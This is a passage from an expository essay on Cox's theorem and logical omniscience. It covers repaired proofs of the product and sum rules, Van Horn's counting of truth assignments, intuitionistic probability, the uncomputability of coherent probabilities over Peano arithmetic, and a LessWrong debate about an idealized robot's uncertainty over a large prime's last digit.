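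The disagreement is about what a system of plausible reasoning is. If it is a table of numbers for one problem, F need not behave well at values outside the table. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, argues that the system should instead have a single plausibility function for all subjects, because it extends deductive logic. Deductive logic uses the same relation of logical consequence for every subject, and whatever is special to a subject goes into the premises. Halpern's twelve cases would then be one premise among infinitely many, and the function would have to handle the others too.

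Halpern had considered this option and thought it perhaps the most reasonable way to recover the theorem. Each domain can be finite if the same F and S apply in every domain and the domains together supply a dense set of triples. This also answers the complaint that R4 excludes a pair of dice, because other problems can supply the plausibilities that the dice do not. However, every version of the theorem known to Halpern still rules out a notion of belief with only finitely many degrees, such as a seven-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true".

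### Why F must be strictly increasing

The simplest finite scale has three values: 0 for what the information refutes, 1 for what it establishes, and 1/2 for everything unsettled. Suppose that Ann, Bea and Cal run a race with exactly one winner. "Ann wins" and "Ann or Bea wins" both have plausibility 1/2. The negation of an unsettled proposition is also unsettled, so S(x) = 1 − x works. For conjunction, F can be the minimum. "Ann wins" is still unsettled given that Ann or Bea wins, so the conjunction of the two propositions, which is equivalent to "Ann wins", has plausibility min(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2.

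The minimum function is continuous and associative, and it never decreases when one of its arguments increases, but no rescaling turns the three values into probabilities. The product rule would require the rescaled value of 1/2 to equal its own square, so that value would have to be 0 or 1, and unsettled propositions would get the same value as refuted or established ones. Halpern credits Dubois and Prade with an earlier example of this kind, which also uses a finite domain and the minimum as F.

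Requiring strict increase excludes this scale. If the reasoner learns that Cal has dropped out, the value of "Ann or Bea wins" rises from 1/2 to 1, while the value of "Ann wins" given that one of them wins stays at 1/2. Ann's chances should improve, but the scale still gives "Ann wins" a value of min(1/2, 1) = 1/2. A reasoner using this scale also could not prefer a bet on two of the runners to a bet on one, which is a practical reason to require strict increase.

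### What the repaired proofs assume

Paris assumes density directly, together with a continuous and strictly increasing F and a decreasing S. Arnborg and Sjödin replace density with refinability, a condition that concerns dividing propositions into finer cases. Terenin and Draper write that refinability resembles density and also applies to infinite domains, but is philosophically more natural in some settings.

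Terenin and Draper assume that any event could happen again. If their axioms hold for a domain, they must also hold for a larger domain made of two copies of it, where the plausibility of "A in the first copy and B in the second" is F applied to the separate plausibilities of A and B. Three copies of Halpern's domain could each supply one of the plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. The two ways of grouping these values under F would then give the plausibility of the same conjunction, so the results would have to be equal.

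Repeating events also adds intermediate values to the plausibility scale. Two copies of an uncertain event are less plausible together than one alone, and their joint plausibility falls towards that of a falsehood as the number of copies grows. A pair of dice therefore satisfies the axioms even though it has finitely many outcomes, because the dice could be thrown again. Halpern's objection to adding imaginary coin tosses to a domain still has some force, since the reasoner must form beliefs about events in which it had no interest. The axiom also assumes that the copies are irrelevant to one another.

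A further axiom in this version requires that if a sequence of ever larger propositions approaches A, their plausibilities rise towards that of A. Terenin and Draper use it to derive that F is strictly increasing and that probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many exclusive propositions. The first result depends on a strong reading of "rise", on which a proposition true in more of the possible cases is always more plausible. If the axiom requires only that plausibilities never fall, the three-valued scale satisfies all five axioms on a finite domain, with the minimum as F.

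Dupré and Tipler avoid associativity by starting from unknown numbers instead of propositions. An unknown number X, such as Beethoven's weight on his fifth birthday, has a plausible value PV(X | C) given information C. The plausible value of a known number is the number itself. Each proposition A has an indicator I_A, which is 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false. The plausibility of A is the plausible value of I_A.

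Two axioms then lead to the product rule. The rescaling axiom says that PV(rX | C) depends only on r and PV(X | C), as it should if a change of units is harmless. Suppose that PV(X | C) = v. The known number v has the same plausible value as X, so rX must have the same plausible value as rv, which is rv. Hence PV(rX | C) = r PV(X | C). The other axiom says that PV(X I_A | C) depends only on PV(X | A, C) when A and C are fixed. Let u be PV(X | A, C). The known number u again has the same plausible value as X, this time given A and C, so

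PV(X I_A | C) = PV(u I_A | C) = u PV(I_A | C).

If X is the indicator of B, this is the product rule. The proof does not require continuity or a dense set of values, and it excludes Halpern's system because the F in that system does not scale in its first argument.

Dupré and Tipler's proof of the sum rule is short because they strengthen the rescaling axiom to cover changes of zero point as well. If a temperature's plausible value is 20 degrees Celsius, for example, it must also be 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Since the indicator of "not A" is 1 − I_A, its plausible value is then 1 minus that of I_A. But the stronger axiom rules out squared probabilities from the start, although they satisfy Cox's requirements. It makes plausible values behave like averages, so a reader who doubts that plausibilities must be probabilities has reason to doubt the axiom too.

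### Plausibility as a share of truth assignments

In his 2017 paper Van Horn drops the requirements that attracted most of these objections. He does not assume that plausibilities are real numbers, or that any two of them can be compared. Nor does he assume that functions such as F and S exist. Information must now take the form of a premise X, a propositional formula that some assignment of true and false makes true. He asks that plausibility preserve four features of classical propositional logic:

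- Equivalence: replacing X by an equivalent formula, or A by a formula equivalent to it given X, leaves the plausibility of A given X unchanged.
- Definition: adding a definition of a new symbol to X does not affect propositions that do not mention the symbol.
- Irrelevance: adding a satisfiable formula that shares no symbols with A or X changes nothing.
- Order: if X entails "A implies B" but not "B implies A", then B is strictly more plausible than A.

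From these Van Horn proves that, on a suitable scale,

P(A | X) = (number of truth assignments satisfying both A and X) / (number satisfying X).

Suppose that n truth assignments satisfy X and that m of them also satisfy A. The proof defines n new symbols, one for each satisfying assignment, so that exactly one of the new symbols is true. A is then equivalent to "one of the first m is true". The old symbols can be defined in terms of the new ones, so the definition requirement lets the reasoner discard the old ones. The plausibility of A given X is therefore the plausibility that one of the first m new symbols is true, given that exactly one of the n is true, and this depends only on m and n.

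Next, the proof adds an irrelevant premise that exactly one of k further symbols is true. This multiplies both counts by k without changing the plausibility, so only the ratio m/n matters. Finally, the order requirement makes a larger ratio strictly more plausible. Each fraction between 0 and 1 therefore corresponds to exactly one plausibility, and the product and sum rules follow by counting. The three-valued scale from the race satisfies the first three requirements but fails the fourth, because a chain of ever weaker propositions can have more than three members.

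Take P(A | A or B), where A and B are atomic. Three of the four truth assignments satisfy the premise, and A is true in two of them:

| A | B | A or B | Counts towards X | Counts towards A and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | yes | yes |
| T | F | T | yes | yes |
| F | T | T | yes | no |
| F | F | F | no | no |

The answer is 2/3. The product rule gives the same result, since A has probability 1/2, "A or B" has probability 3/4, and 1/2 divided by 3/4 is 2/3. Cox's theorem does not determine this number. If A and B were independent with probability 1/10 each, "A or B" would have probability 0.19, and P(A | A or B) would be 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. The 2017 theorem excludes such starting values unless the premise supports them. For the robot's prime, if the premise is only that exactly one of four digits is correct, each digit has probability 1/4, with no need for a separate principle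 of symmetry.

Van Horn argues that a reasoner can give every assignment equal weight and still learn, provided the premise includes the relevant background information. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected equal weighting because, after any run of successes, it would still give the next trial a probability of 1/2. Van Horn answers that Carnap left the background information out. Someone who thinks a coin may be biased can add a formula to state that exactly one of many possible biases is correct, and use further symbols to link each bias to the toss results. Counting assignments then makes heads more plausible after a run of heads.

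This answer works only if propositions can express all of a reasoner's background information. Van Horn (2017) leaves open whether formulas can capture the soft evidence that his earlier version allowed, and works out only what follows if they can. His numbers are also unique only for someone who accepts classical logic, since he does not try to cover the alternatives.

### Classical logic as a premise

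According to Terenin and Draper, the philosopher Mark Colyvan observes in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004) that the theorem requires the law of the excluded middle, the principle that "A or not A" is always true. Because the theorem assumes classical logic, it cannot be evidence for that logic or refute someone who rejects probability because they reason with another one. Jaynes's claim that the rules of probability are valid for logic in general therefore goes further than the proof.

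The standard argument for the sum rule depends on this premise and breaks down in intuitionistic logic. Supporters of that logic accept "A or B" only when they can establish one of the two, so they do not accept "A or not A" for every A. They also reject the general step from "not not A" to A. Two of the nine equivalences in the standard proof therefore fail: double negation and "not (A and B)" = "not A or not B". The regrouping that makes F associative is still valid.

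Probability does not have to disappear along with classical logic. Brian Weatherson, in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003), defines a probability function relative to any consequence relation, meaning any account of what follows from what. The function must satisfy four conditions:

- A statement from which everything follows has probability 0.
- A statement that follows from no premises at all has probability 1.
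- If B follows from A, then P(A) is no greater than P(B).
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

With classical consequence, "A or not A" has probability 1 and "A and not A" has probability 0, so the fourth condition gives the sum rule. With intuitionistic consequence, "A and not A" still has probability 0, but "A or not A" can have any probability. The condition then gives P(A) + P(not A) = P(A or not A), which may be less than 1. Someone with little evidence about A could give A probability 0.3 and its negation 0.2.

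Shafer's belief functions also allow low values for both A and "not A", but they treat disjunctions differently. They let a person who knows nothing about a coin have a degree of belief of 0 in heads, 0 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". Weatherson's fourth condition forbids this, so his functions are closer to ordinary probability.

David Jehle and Weatherson apply the definition to uncertainty about logic itself in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). Every classical probability function meets the intuitionistic conditions, because whatever follows intuitionistically also follows classically. A weighted average of a classical function and an intuitionistic one meets them too. If an agent gives weight 0.8 to a classical function and 0.2 to an intuitionistic one that assigns 0.5 to "A or not A", its probability for "A or not A" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The agent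 can therefore doubt a law of classical logic and still meet the intuitionistic conditions. But it must be certain of every theorem of intuitionistic logic, however long the proof, so adopting a weaker logic reduces the number of required certainties without removing the requirement of logical omniscience.

### Propositions with quantifiers

David Chapman objects in *Probability theory does not extend logic* that Cox's theorem concerns only propositional logic. Most serious reasoning also uses the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", which propositional logic lacks. A reasoner could therefore be certain that every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, yet give the same claim about 101 a probability of 1/2, without violating any of Van Horn's five requirements.

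Van Horn notes that a finite domain avoids this problem if every object has a name, because "for all x" can then be replaced by a conjunction with one clause for each object. A statement about all the whole numbers would need an infinite conjunction, which is not a formula of propositional logic. One could take the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer finite conjunctions, but that limit depends on the premise. If the clauses are unrelated atomic propositions, Van Horn's counting rule gives a conjunction of n of them a probability of 1/2^n. This tends to zero as n grows, so a reasoner that knew nothing about the generalisation would be certain that it was false.

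Chapman's objection does not invalidate the theorem, but it limits how the theorem applies to arithmetic, whose axioms contain quantifiers. To apply Cox's requirements there, one must first extend the equivalence requirement from truth tables to first-order logic. This means deciding whether a reasoner has to respect equivalences that no mechanical check is guaranteed to settle.

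## How certainty about premises spreads to their consequences

Under the product and sum rules, if the premises are certain, so is everything they entail, even though neither rule refers to proofs. In the derivations below, the state of information X stays fixed, so P(A) is short for P(A | X). Until quantifiers are reintroduced, "entails" means truth-table entailment.

### Three facts about entailment

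Suppose that A entails B and that P(A) is positive. B is true in every row of the truth table in which A is true, so "A and B" is equivalent to A. The product rule then gives

P(A) = P(A and B) = P(B | A) P(A),

and dividing by P(A) leaves P(B | A) = 1. A reasoner who learns A must therefore be certain of B. Moreover, P(B) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(not A and B), so it is at least P(A and B), which here equals P(A). A statement is never more probable than what it entails.

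If A and B are equivalent, each entails the other, so P(A) = P(B). For truth-table equivalence this only repeats Van Horn's requirement R2.1, but the result also holds when the equivalence depends on X. Suppose X makes "A if and only if B" certain. Then "A and not B" and "not A and B" both have probability 0, because each contradicts it, so P(A) and P(B) both equal P(A and B). This holds whether the certainty comes from a definition, a reliable witness or an axiom.

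The last of the three facts concerns a premise and an implication that may both be uncertain. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so

P(A implies B) = 1 − P(A and not B).

Now P(A and not B) = P(A) − P(A and B), and P(A and B) is at most P(B). Hence P(A and not B) is at least P(A) − P(B), and rearranging gives

P(B) ≥ P(A) + P(A implies B) − 1.

If P(A) = 0.9 and P(A implies B) = 0.8, then P(B) is at least 0.7. It is also at most 0.8, because B entails "A implies B". The two extremes differ only in what happens when A is false:

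| Case | Probability when P(B) is lowest | Probability when P(B) is highest |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A and not B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| not A and B | 0 | 0.1 |
| not A and not B | 0.1 | 0 |

If the reasoner is certain of both A and "A implies B", the inequality gives P(B) = 1, which is modus ponens. Deduction is thus the special case of the probability rules in which the premises have probability 1. The inequality extends modus ponens to uncertain premises, so it can be called "the modus ponens bound".

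The probability of the implication differs from the conditional probability P(B | A), which in the example is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The difference is much larger when A is improbable. If a lottery ticket has one chance in a million, "this ticket wins implies that the moon is made of cheese" has a probability of at least 0.999999, because the ticket will almost certainly lose. But a win would not change the probability that the moon is made of cheese. The implication's high probability does not make that claim likely, because with P(A) at one in a million the modus ponens bound guarantees nothing about the moon.

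### An addition in 587 steps

A very simple calculator could find 298 + 587 by starting at 298 and adding 1 repeatedly until it has counted 587 steps, which brings it to 885. Let S₀ be the equation 298 + 0 = 298, S₁ the equation 298 + 1 = 299, and so on up to S₅₈₇, which is 298 + 587 = 885. Each step corresponds to an implication from one equation to the next.

Suppose a reasoner is certain of S₀ and of all 587 implications. The modus ponens bound gives probability 1 to S₁, then to S₂, and so on up to S₅₈₇. The number of steps makes no difference. It also doesn't matter whether the reasoner has carried out any of them, since the derivation uses only the probabilities of the premises.

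A reasoner that is certain of S₀ but gives the sum a probability of 0.5 must therefore doubt at least one step. For example, it might be certain that 298 + 100 = 398 but give 298 + 101 = 399 a probability of 0.5. It must then also give a probability of 0.5 to the implication from the first equation to the second, so it doubts that adding 1 to both sides of the first equation keeps them equal. This doubt is strange because the reasoner has already accepted the same kind of step a hundred times.

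The doubt looks less strange when the reasoner spreads it out. Applying the modus ponens bound 587 times gives

P(S₅₈₇) ≥ 1 − (the sum of the probabilities that each step fails),

where a step fails if its implication is false. To bring the sum down to 0.5, the failure probabilities need to add up to only 0.5, an average of about 0.00085 per step. The reasoner can be more than 99.9% sure of every step and still treat the result as a coin toss.

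If each of the 587 steps has a 0.001 probability of failing, the rules guarantee only a probability of 1 − 0.587 = 0.413 that the whole chain is true. This is the worst case, in which no two steps ever fail together, so their failure probabilities add up to 0.587. If instead each equation has a probability of 0.999 given that all the earlier ones are true, the product rule gives the whole chain a probability of 0.999 to the power 587, or about 0.556. With 1,000 steps, the worst-case guarantee would be zero, while the product would still be about 0.37.

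The minimum probability that a proof guarantees for its conclusion also depends on the number of steps. Adding the numbers column by column takes three steps, and if each step has a 0.001 probability of failing, the sum has a probability of at least 0.997. Someone who accepts both proofs with this failure rate has to assign a probability that meets both minimums, so the higher one, from the shorter proof, applies. If every step is certain, every proof guarantees a probability of 1.

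### From short equivalences to every tautology

The proof of Cox's theorem applies R2.1 only to a few short forms. But a reasoner that respects those forms for all propositions and in every state of information has to respect every tautology. A bounded reasoner therefore can't do this and remain uncommitted about a tautology with a hundred letters.

One part of the argument is that the reasoner can make replacements inside longer sentences. Suppose that A and A′ have equal probability in every state of information. The sum rule gives "not A" and "not A′" equal probability. For any C, the product rule gives

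P(A and C) = P(A | C) P(C) = P(A′ | C) P(C) = P(A′ and C).

If P(C) is 0, both conjunctions have probability 0. "Not" and "and" are enough to write every compound proposition, so repeating these two steps justifies the replacement at any depth of nesting.

The other part is that short replacements are enough to expose any tautology. Take modus ponens written as a single proposition, "((A implies B) and A) implies B". An implication is equivalent to "not the first, or the second", so this becomes

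not ((not A or B) and A) or B.

De Morgan's laws and double negation move the negation inwards:

(A and not B) or not A or B.

Finally, distributing "or" over "and", much as multiplication distributes over addition, gives

(A or not A or B) and (not B or not A or B).

Each bracket contains a letter and its negation, so each is true in every row.

The same procedure reduces any proposition to a conjunction of brackets in which letters and negated letters are joined by "or". If some bracket contains no letter together with its negation, a row of the truth table makes that bracket false, so the original proposition was not a tautology. Every bracket in a reduced tautology must therefore contain a pair such as "A or not A", and the sum rule gives such brackets probability 1. Since no replacement changed the probability, the original tautology also had probability 1. A reasoner that gives a long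 tautology a probability of 0.9 must therefore have given different probabilities to the two sides of some short equivalence.

The forms that occur in the proof of Cox's theorem are enough for this. The mathematician Edward Huntington showed in 1933 that all of Boolean algebra follows from the commutative law, the associative law and one further equation. The proof of the sum rule uses a version of that further equation, "(A or not B) and (not A or not B)" = "not B". Restricting R2.1 to the forms the proof needs would therefore not weaken it, as long as the letters in those forms can still stand for any proposition.

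### When an equation becomes a tautological consequence

R2.1 covers only truth-table equivalence. In a footnote to his 2003 guide, Van Horn allows atomic propositions to have internal structure, such as "x = e", where e is any numeric expression. "298 + 587 = 885" and "298 + 587 = 886" can therefore both be atomic propositions. R1 to R5 allow each to have any probability from 0 to 1, so a reasoner can be certain of both without violating these requirements.

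In his 2017 paper, Van Horn explains that the structure inside an atomic proposition has no logical effect until someone adds axioms that state its meaning. He uses the relation "x precedes y in some ordering". Suppose the premise is that Ann precedes Bea and Bea precedes Cal. In a truth table, "Ann precedes Cal" is a third, unrelated letter, so his rule of counting truth assignments gives it a probability of 1/2. One axiom for orderings is that if x precedes y and y precedes z, then x precedes z. After the instance of this axiom for Ann, Bea and Cal is added to the premise, only one truth assignment satisfies the premise, and the probability rises to 1.

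The same happens with the addition. Let X contain S₀ and the 587 implications. They involve 588 atomic propositions, so the truth table has about 10^177 rows, and X is true in exactly one of them, the row in which all the equations are true. The sum now follows from X by truth tables alone, so its probability must be 1. If any one of the implications were missing, there would be a row in which X was true and the sum false, and the requirements would again allow any probability for the sum.

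These implications are instances of general axioms. In Peano arithmetic, or PA, the main one is that m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1 for all m and n. Truth tables do not connect this sentence with its instances. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) connect them in *Logical Induction* by adding the axioms of first-order logic to the premises. They treat equations and sentences that begin with "there is" as atomic, and write "for all" as "there is no exception". One of the added axioms is that if something holds for all numbers, it holds for 298. With these axioms, modus ponens is the only rule a proof needs.

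A reasoner that keeps R2.1 exactly as Van Horn wrote it must still be certain of every theorem of arithmetic if X makes the axioms of first-order logic and of PA certain. Each line of a proof is either an axiom or follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines. If those two lines have probability 1, the modus ponens bound gives the new line probability 1 as well. The requirement of logical omniscience about arithmetic therefore comes from what X contains, even if R2 doesn't mention quantifiers.

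Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of how much this demands. Let A be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If A is true, it is provable in arithmetic, and so is the statement that 1 + 1 = 2 implies A. A statement is never more probable than what it entails, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure of A as of 1 + 1 = 2.

For any one theorem, X needs only finitely many axioms, since a proof has finitely many lines. Van Horn makes a similar point about propositional logic, where, by the compactness theorem, whatever follows from a set of premises follows from a finite part of it. But no finite part of PA is enough to prove all its theorems. The premise in his 2017 paper is a single formula, so it could make some of these theorems certain but not all of them. A state of information in his earlier sense could make them all certain.

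Three relations can thus go by the name of equivalence:

| Relation | Example | What X must make certain | Mechanical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tautological equivalence | "A and B" and "B and A" | Nothing | Always ends |
| First-order equivalence | "Some number is even and square" and "Some number is square and even" | The axioms of first-order logic | Ends if the sentences are equivalent, but may otherwise run forever |
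| Equivalence in PA | "298 + 587 = 885" and "0 = 0" | The axioms of first-order logic and of PA | Ends if the sentences are equivalent, but may otherwise run forever |

The equivalence in the first-order logic example is not tautological, though it looks it. It swaps "even" and "square" inside a sentence that begins with "some", and truth tables treat any such sentence as a single letter.

Near the end of his 2003 guide, Van Horn extends R2, though not to quantifiers or arithmetic, by adding two conventions that he calls convenient but not necessary. The first is that if X is inconsistent, every proposition has the plausibility of a known truth. The second is that if X already makes B certainly false, every proposition has that same plausibility given B and X. These conventions match the classical rule that a contradiction entails everything, and they remove the need for conditions such as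 "P(A) is positive" in many theorems.

If X includes arithmetic, it refutes 298 + 587 = 886, so under the second convention every proposition would have probability 1 on the supposition that this equation is true. A reasoner could therefore learn nothing by asking what would follow if a refutable conjecture were true. Garrabrant and colleagues note that mathematicians handle such questions better. When asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, mathematicians may answer that some elliptic curves would not be modular, not that everything would follow.

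### The cost of respecting tautologies

Some methods recognise many tautologies faster than truth tables do, but no known method is fast for every proposition. Here "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proposition's length. Stephen Cook's 1971 result that recognising tautologies is coNP-complete gives a theoretical reason to expect that no such method exists.

The class coNP consists of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has short evidence that a machine can check quickly. For tautologies, the evidence is a single row of the truth table in which the proposition is false. Testing for tautologies is complete for coNP, meaning that every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it, so a fast test would give a fast method for all of them. It would also prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. P = NP is roughly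 the claim that a machine can find solutions quickly whenever it can check them quickly.

Some coherent reasoners are still fast. A dogmatic reasoner, certain about everything, can choose one row, such as the row in which all atomic propositions are true, and give every proposition probability 1 or 0 according to its value there. It satisfies both rules and respects every tautology, and it is quick because it never checks another row. A reasoner that leaves every row possible, as Van Horn's counting rule does when there are no premises, gives probability 1 to all tautologies and nothing else. Anyone who could compute its probabilities quickly could therefore also recognise tautologies quickly.

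Even the dogmatic reasoner has difficulty with premises, because it must choose a row in which the premise X is true. Suppose a program could quickly compute coherent probabilities given any X that is true in at least one row. We could then use it to compute P(A₁ | X), where A₁ is the first letter in X. If the result is positive, we add A₁ to the premise, and otherwise we add "not A₁". We then do the same for each remaining letter, using the enlarged premise each time. The statements we have added then describe a complete row with positive probability, so X must be true in that row. The program would let us solve any timetable or puzzle that we could write as a formula, and this too would prove that P = NP.

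### Why no program is coherent about arithmetic

No program, however long it runs, can correctly decide for every sentence of arithmetic whether it is a theorem of PA. Such a program could determine whether any other program eventually halts by checking whether "this program halts" is a theorem. If the program halts, a record of its run can serve as a proof in PA that it does. If it never halts, PA does not prove that it halts, provided that PA proves no false statements of this kind. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether another program halts.

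In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of inductive reasoning, that its language should be rich enough for science and that its probabilities should be accessible. They take the language of arithmetic as a minimum for the first condition and computability as the ideal for the second. They remark in their conclusion that giving every theorem probability 1 requires some means of determining what is a theorem, which no program has.

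That remark is not a proof by itself. A coherent function may also give probability 1 to sentences that PA leaves undecided, so one cannot simply read off the theorems from its certainties. Their actual proof avoids this problem. They consider any function P that meets two conditions:

- If PA proves A, then P(A) = 1.
- If PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Suppose a program computes P, meaning that for any sentence and any margin of error, however small, it returns a fraction within that margin of the sentence's probability. The plan is to go through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic and select either the sentence or its negation at each step, keeping the probability of everything selected so far positive.

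Let C be the conjunction of the sentences selected so far, and let A be the next sentence on the list. Since

P(C and A) + P(C and not A) = P(C) > 0,

at least one of the two probabilities on the left is positive. The program computes both with smaller and smaller margins until one of them is clearly above zero. An estimate of 0.003 with a margin of 0.001 would be enough, for example. It then selects A or "not A" accordingly. The program could never confirm in this way that a probability is exactly zero, but it does not need to, and the search always ends because one of the two probabilities really is positive. This is the same procedure that solved the puzzle, except that the list of questions never ends.

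Call the resulting set of sentences T. It is complete, because it contains every sentence or its negation. It is also consistent with PA. If it weren't, PA would refute the conjunction of finitely many selected sentences, and that conjunction would have probability 0, which the program never allows. T contains every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the program never selects it. T is also computable, because one can find out whether it contains a given sentence by running the program until it reaches that sentence on the list.

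If PA is consistent, no such set exists. J. B. Rosser's stronger form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can recognise leaves some sentence undecided. T would be such an extension, because it could serve as its own set of axioms, yet it would decide every sentence. No program can therefore compute P.

Requiring only lower estimates that converge to P over time is no weaker than requiring P to be computable, because P(A) = 1 − P(not A). Lower estimates for "not A" therefore give upper estimates for A, and the two together compute P. So in arithmetic, even a reasoner that is certain about everything cannot be both coherent and computable.

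Mercier and colleagues show that a program can still approach a coherent function in the limit. It goes through the list of sentences and accepts each one that is consistent with PA and the sentences already accepted. The program cannot rule out a future conflict, so it accepts sentences provisionally and revises its choices whenever it finds a contradiction. The revisions eventually stop for each sentence. Giving accepted sentences probability 1 and the others 0 produces a coherent function, and weighted averages of several such functions produce intermediate probabilities.

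But no one can tell at any finite stage how close the current estimate is to its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless to finite beings. They reject the comparison with large-sample statistics, which also relies on limits, because statisticians have some guarantees about how quickly their estimates converge.

Coherence is even harder to achieve if we also require the probability of a statement about all numbers to equal the limit of the probabilities of ever longer conjunctions of its instances. Mercier and colleagues call this Gaifman's condition, after the logician Haim Gaifman. An example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. PA proves or refutes each instance by calculation. If the conjecture is true, every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, so the conjecture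 itself must also have probability 1, whether or not it has a proof.

The same reasoning extends to sentences with more quantifiers, so every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true sentences, so no program can compute these probabilities, even in the limit. Mercier and colleagues also prove that the condition follows if one admits only interpretations in which the numbers are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on. They therefore had to give up that natural restriction as well to obtain their limit-computable function.

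Without Gaifman's condition, a coherent reasoner that is certain of PA can still be uncertain about sentences that PA leaves undecided. Yuan describes the reasoner's probabilities as a distribution over the models of PA. "PA is consistent" is true in some of these models and false in others, so its probability can lie between 0 and 1. If the reasoner comes to believe this sentence, it discards the models in which the sentence is false. But a theorem of PA is true in every model, so its probability is already 1 and a proof cannot change it.

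If a computation ends, its output is never among the undecided sentences. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that PA can prove what any terminating computation outputs, so every coherent function must give the correct output probability 1. The paper describes coherence as the final state of knowledge of a reasoner that could think forever. For the robot's bet on the 3^^^3-th prime, the coherent probabilities are therefore 1 for the correct last digit and 0 for the other three.

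## Whether this binds a reasoner that has not found the proof

A robot that assigns a probability of 1/4 to each possible last digit of the 3^^^3-th prime is not coherent about arithmetic. In 2014, Manfred and a reader called Kurros argued on LessWrong about whether Cox's theorem rules out these probabilities. Manfred thought it does, while Kurros thought that a robot without a proof is simply uncertain and that the theorem was made for uncertain reasoners.

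### The exchange between Manfred and Kurros

The argument began with the claim that giving some probability to a wrong digit amounts to giving some to 0 = 1. In a comment under Manfred's post, Kurros answered that this holds only if the robot knows the digit is wrong. People constantly give some probability to false propositions before finding out they are false.

Both sides could appeal to Manfred's paraphrase of Cox's requirement about logic: "When you're completely certain, your plausibilities should satisfy the rules of classical logic." The paraphrase leaves open what one must be certain of. If certainty about the axioms is enough, the requirement already applies to the robot. If the robot must also be certain of what follows from the axioms, the requirement has no effect until the robot finds a proof.

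Manfred took the first view. In a later post he argued that the axioms determine one true probability distribution over the statements they settle, with 1 for whatever follows from them and 0 for its negation. A robot could reach this distribution by applying the product rule repeatedly, though it might need 4^^^3 steps. Any robot that assigns different probabilities to these statements must break the product rule somewhere.

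Kurros replied that Manfred was conditioning the robot's probabilities on proofs it did not have, and proposed treating a proof like any other evidence. Someone who rolled a die forever would learn how often it lands on one, but still needs an opinion before the first roll. The comparison is imperfect because the axioms already settle the digit, whereas nothing the roller knows settles the future rolls.

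His practical argument is stronger. A robot has to decide whether a calculation is worth the computing time. If someone offers it a dollar for naming the last digit of a large prime, it expects 25 cents from guessing and a dollar from calculating first, so the calculation is worth up to 75 cents of computing time. A robot with Manfred's distribution already gives one digit probability 1, so it would value the calculation at nothing. The distribution therefore cannot help a robot decide when to calculate. Kurros added that even a finished proof may leave some doubt if it is very long, since cosmic rays can corrupt a computer's memory.

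### What Jaynes's desiderata require

One reader told Manfred that he could not find the disputed requirement in Jaynes. Manfred placed it under the second of Jaynes's desiderata, qualitative correspondence with common sense, but admitted he was not sure where it came in. The requirement is unlikely to belong there, because Jaynes uses that desideratum to fix the direction in which plausibilities move. For example, if A becomes more plausible and the plausibility of B given A stays the same, "A and B" must not become less plausible.

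The third desideratum, consistency, has three parts:

- IIIa: if the robot can reason out a conclusion in more than one way, every possible way must give the same result.
- IIIb: the robot takes into account all its relevant evidence and does not arbitrarily ignore some of it.
- IIIc: if the robot's state of knowledge is the same in two problems, apart from the labels on the propositions, it gives the same plausibilities in both.

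The reader relied on IIIc. He argued that two statements can be equivalent without being known to be equivalent. Someone can know that x = 298 + 587 without knowing that x = 885, and may then believe the two statements to different degrees. But IIIc applies to the same state of knowledge in two problems, not to two equivalent propositions within one problem. It also leaves open whether a state of knowledge includes consequences that the robot has not drawn. If it does not, the robot knows nothing that distinguishes 3 from 7, and IIIc supports giving them equal probabilities. If it does, the axioms distinguish 3 from 7, and the two are no longer symmetric.

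IIIa supports Manfred's view, because "every possible way" includes ways the robot has not tried. Symmetry gives the correct digit a probability of 1/4 and a proof gives it 1, so the two ways disagree. IIIb also supports his view to some extent, because the axioms are relevant to the digit and a robot that has used them only to exclude even digits and 5 has left most of their content unused. However, a robot that stops because it has run out of time is not ignoring evidence arbitrarily.

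Other remarks by Jaynes support the same conclusion as IIIa. He observes that the conclusion of a long chain of deductions is as certain as its premises. In *Plausible Reasoning*, a draft of his opening chapters, he writes that conflicting with Aristotelian logic where it applies would be a "fatal objection" to any new logic. He also dismisses the symbols for "for all" and "there is" in that draft as abbreviations of plain English. So he did not mean to limit agreement with logic to truth tables in the way Van Horn's requirements do.

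Yet Jaynes's examples of plausible reasoning need a robot like Kurros's. Following Pólya, Jaynes holds that even pure mathematicians rely on weak forms of inference most of the time. One of these forms is that if A entails B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more plausible. In this case the product rule gives

P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B).

If a conjecture has probability 0.3 and one of its consequences has probability 0.6, a mathematician who verifies the consequence raises the conjecture's probability to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. But if the consequence is a calculation in arithmetic, a coherent reasoner certain of the axioms already gives it probability 1, so checking it could never support the conjecture.

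Jaynes leaves the plausibility of A given B and C undefined when B and C contradict each other, and he does not ask his robot to reason from such premises. If the robot's premises include the axioms of arithmetic, supposing a wrong digit contradicts them. Until the robot has worked out the right digit, it cannot tell for which of the four digits its conditional plausibilities are defined.

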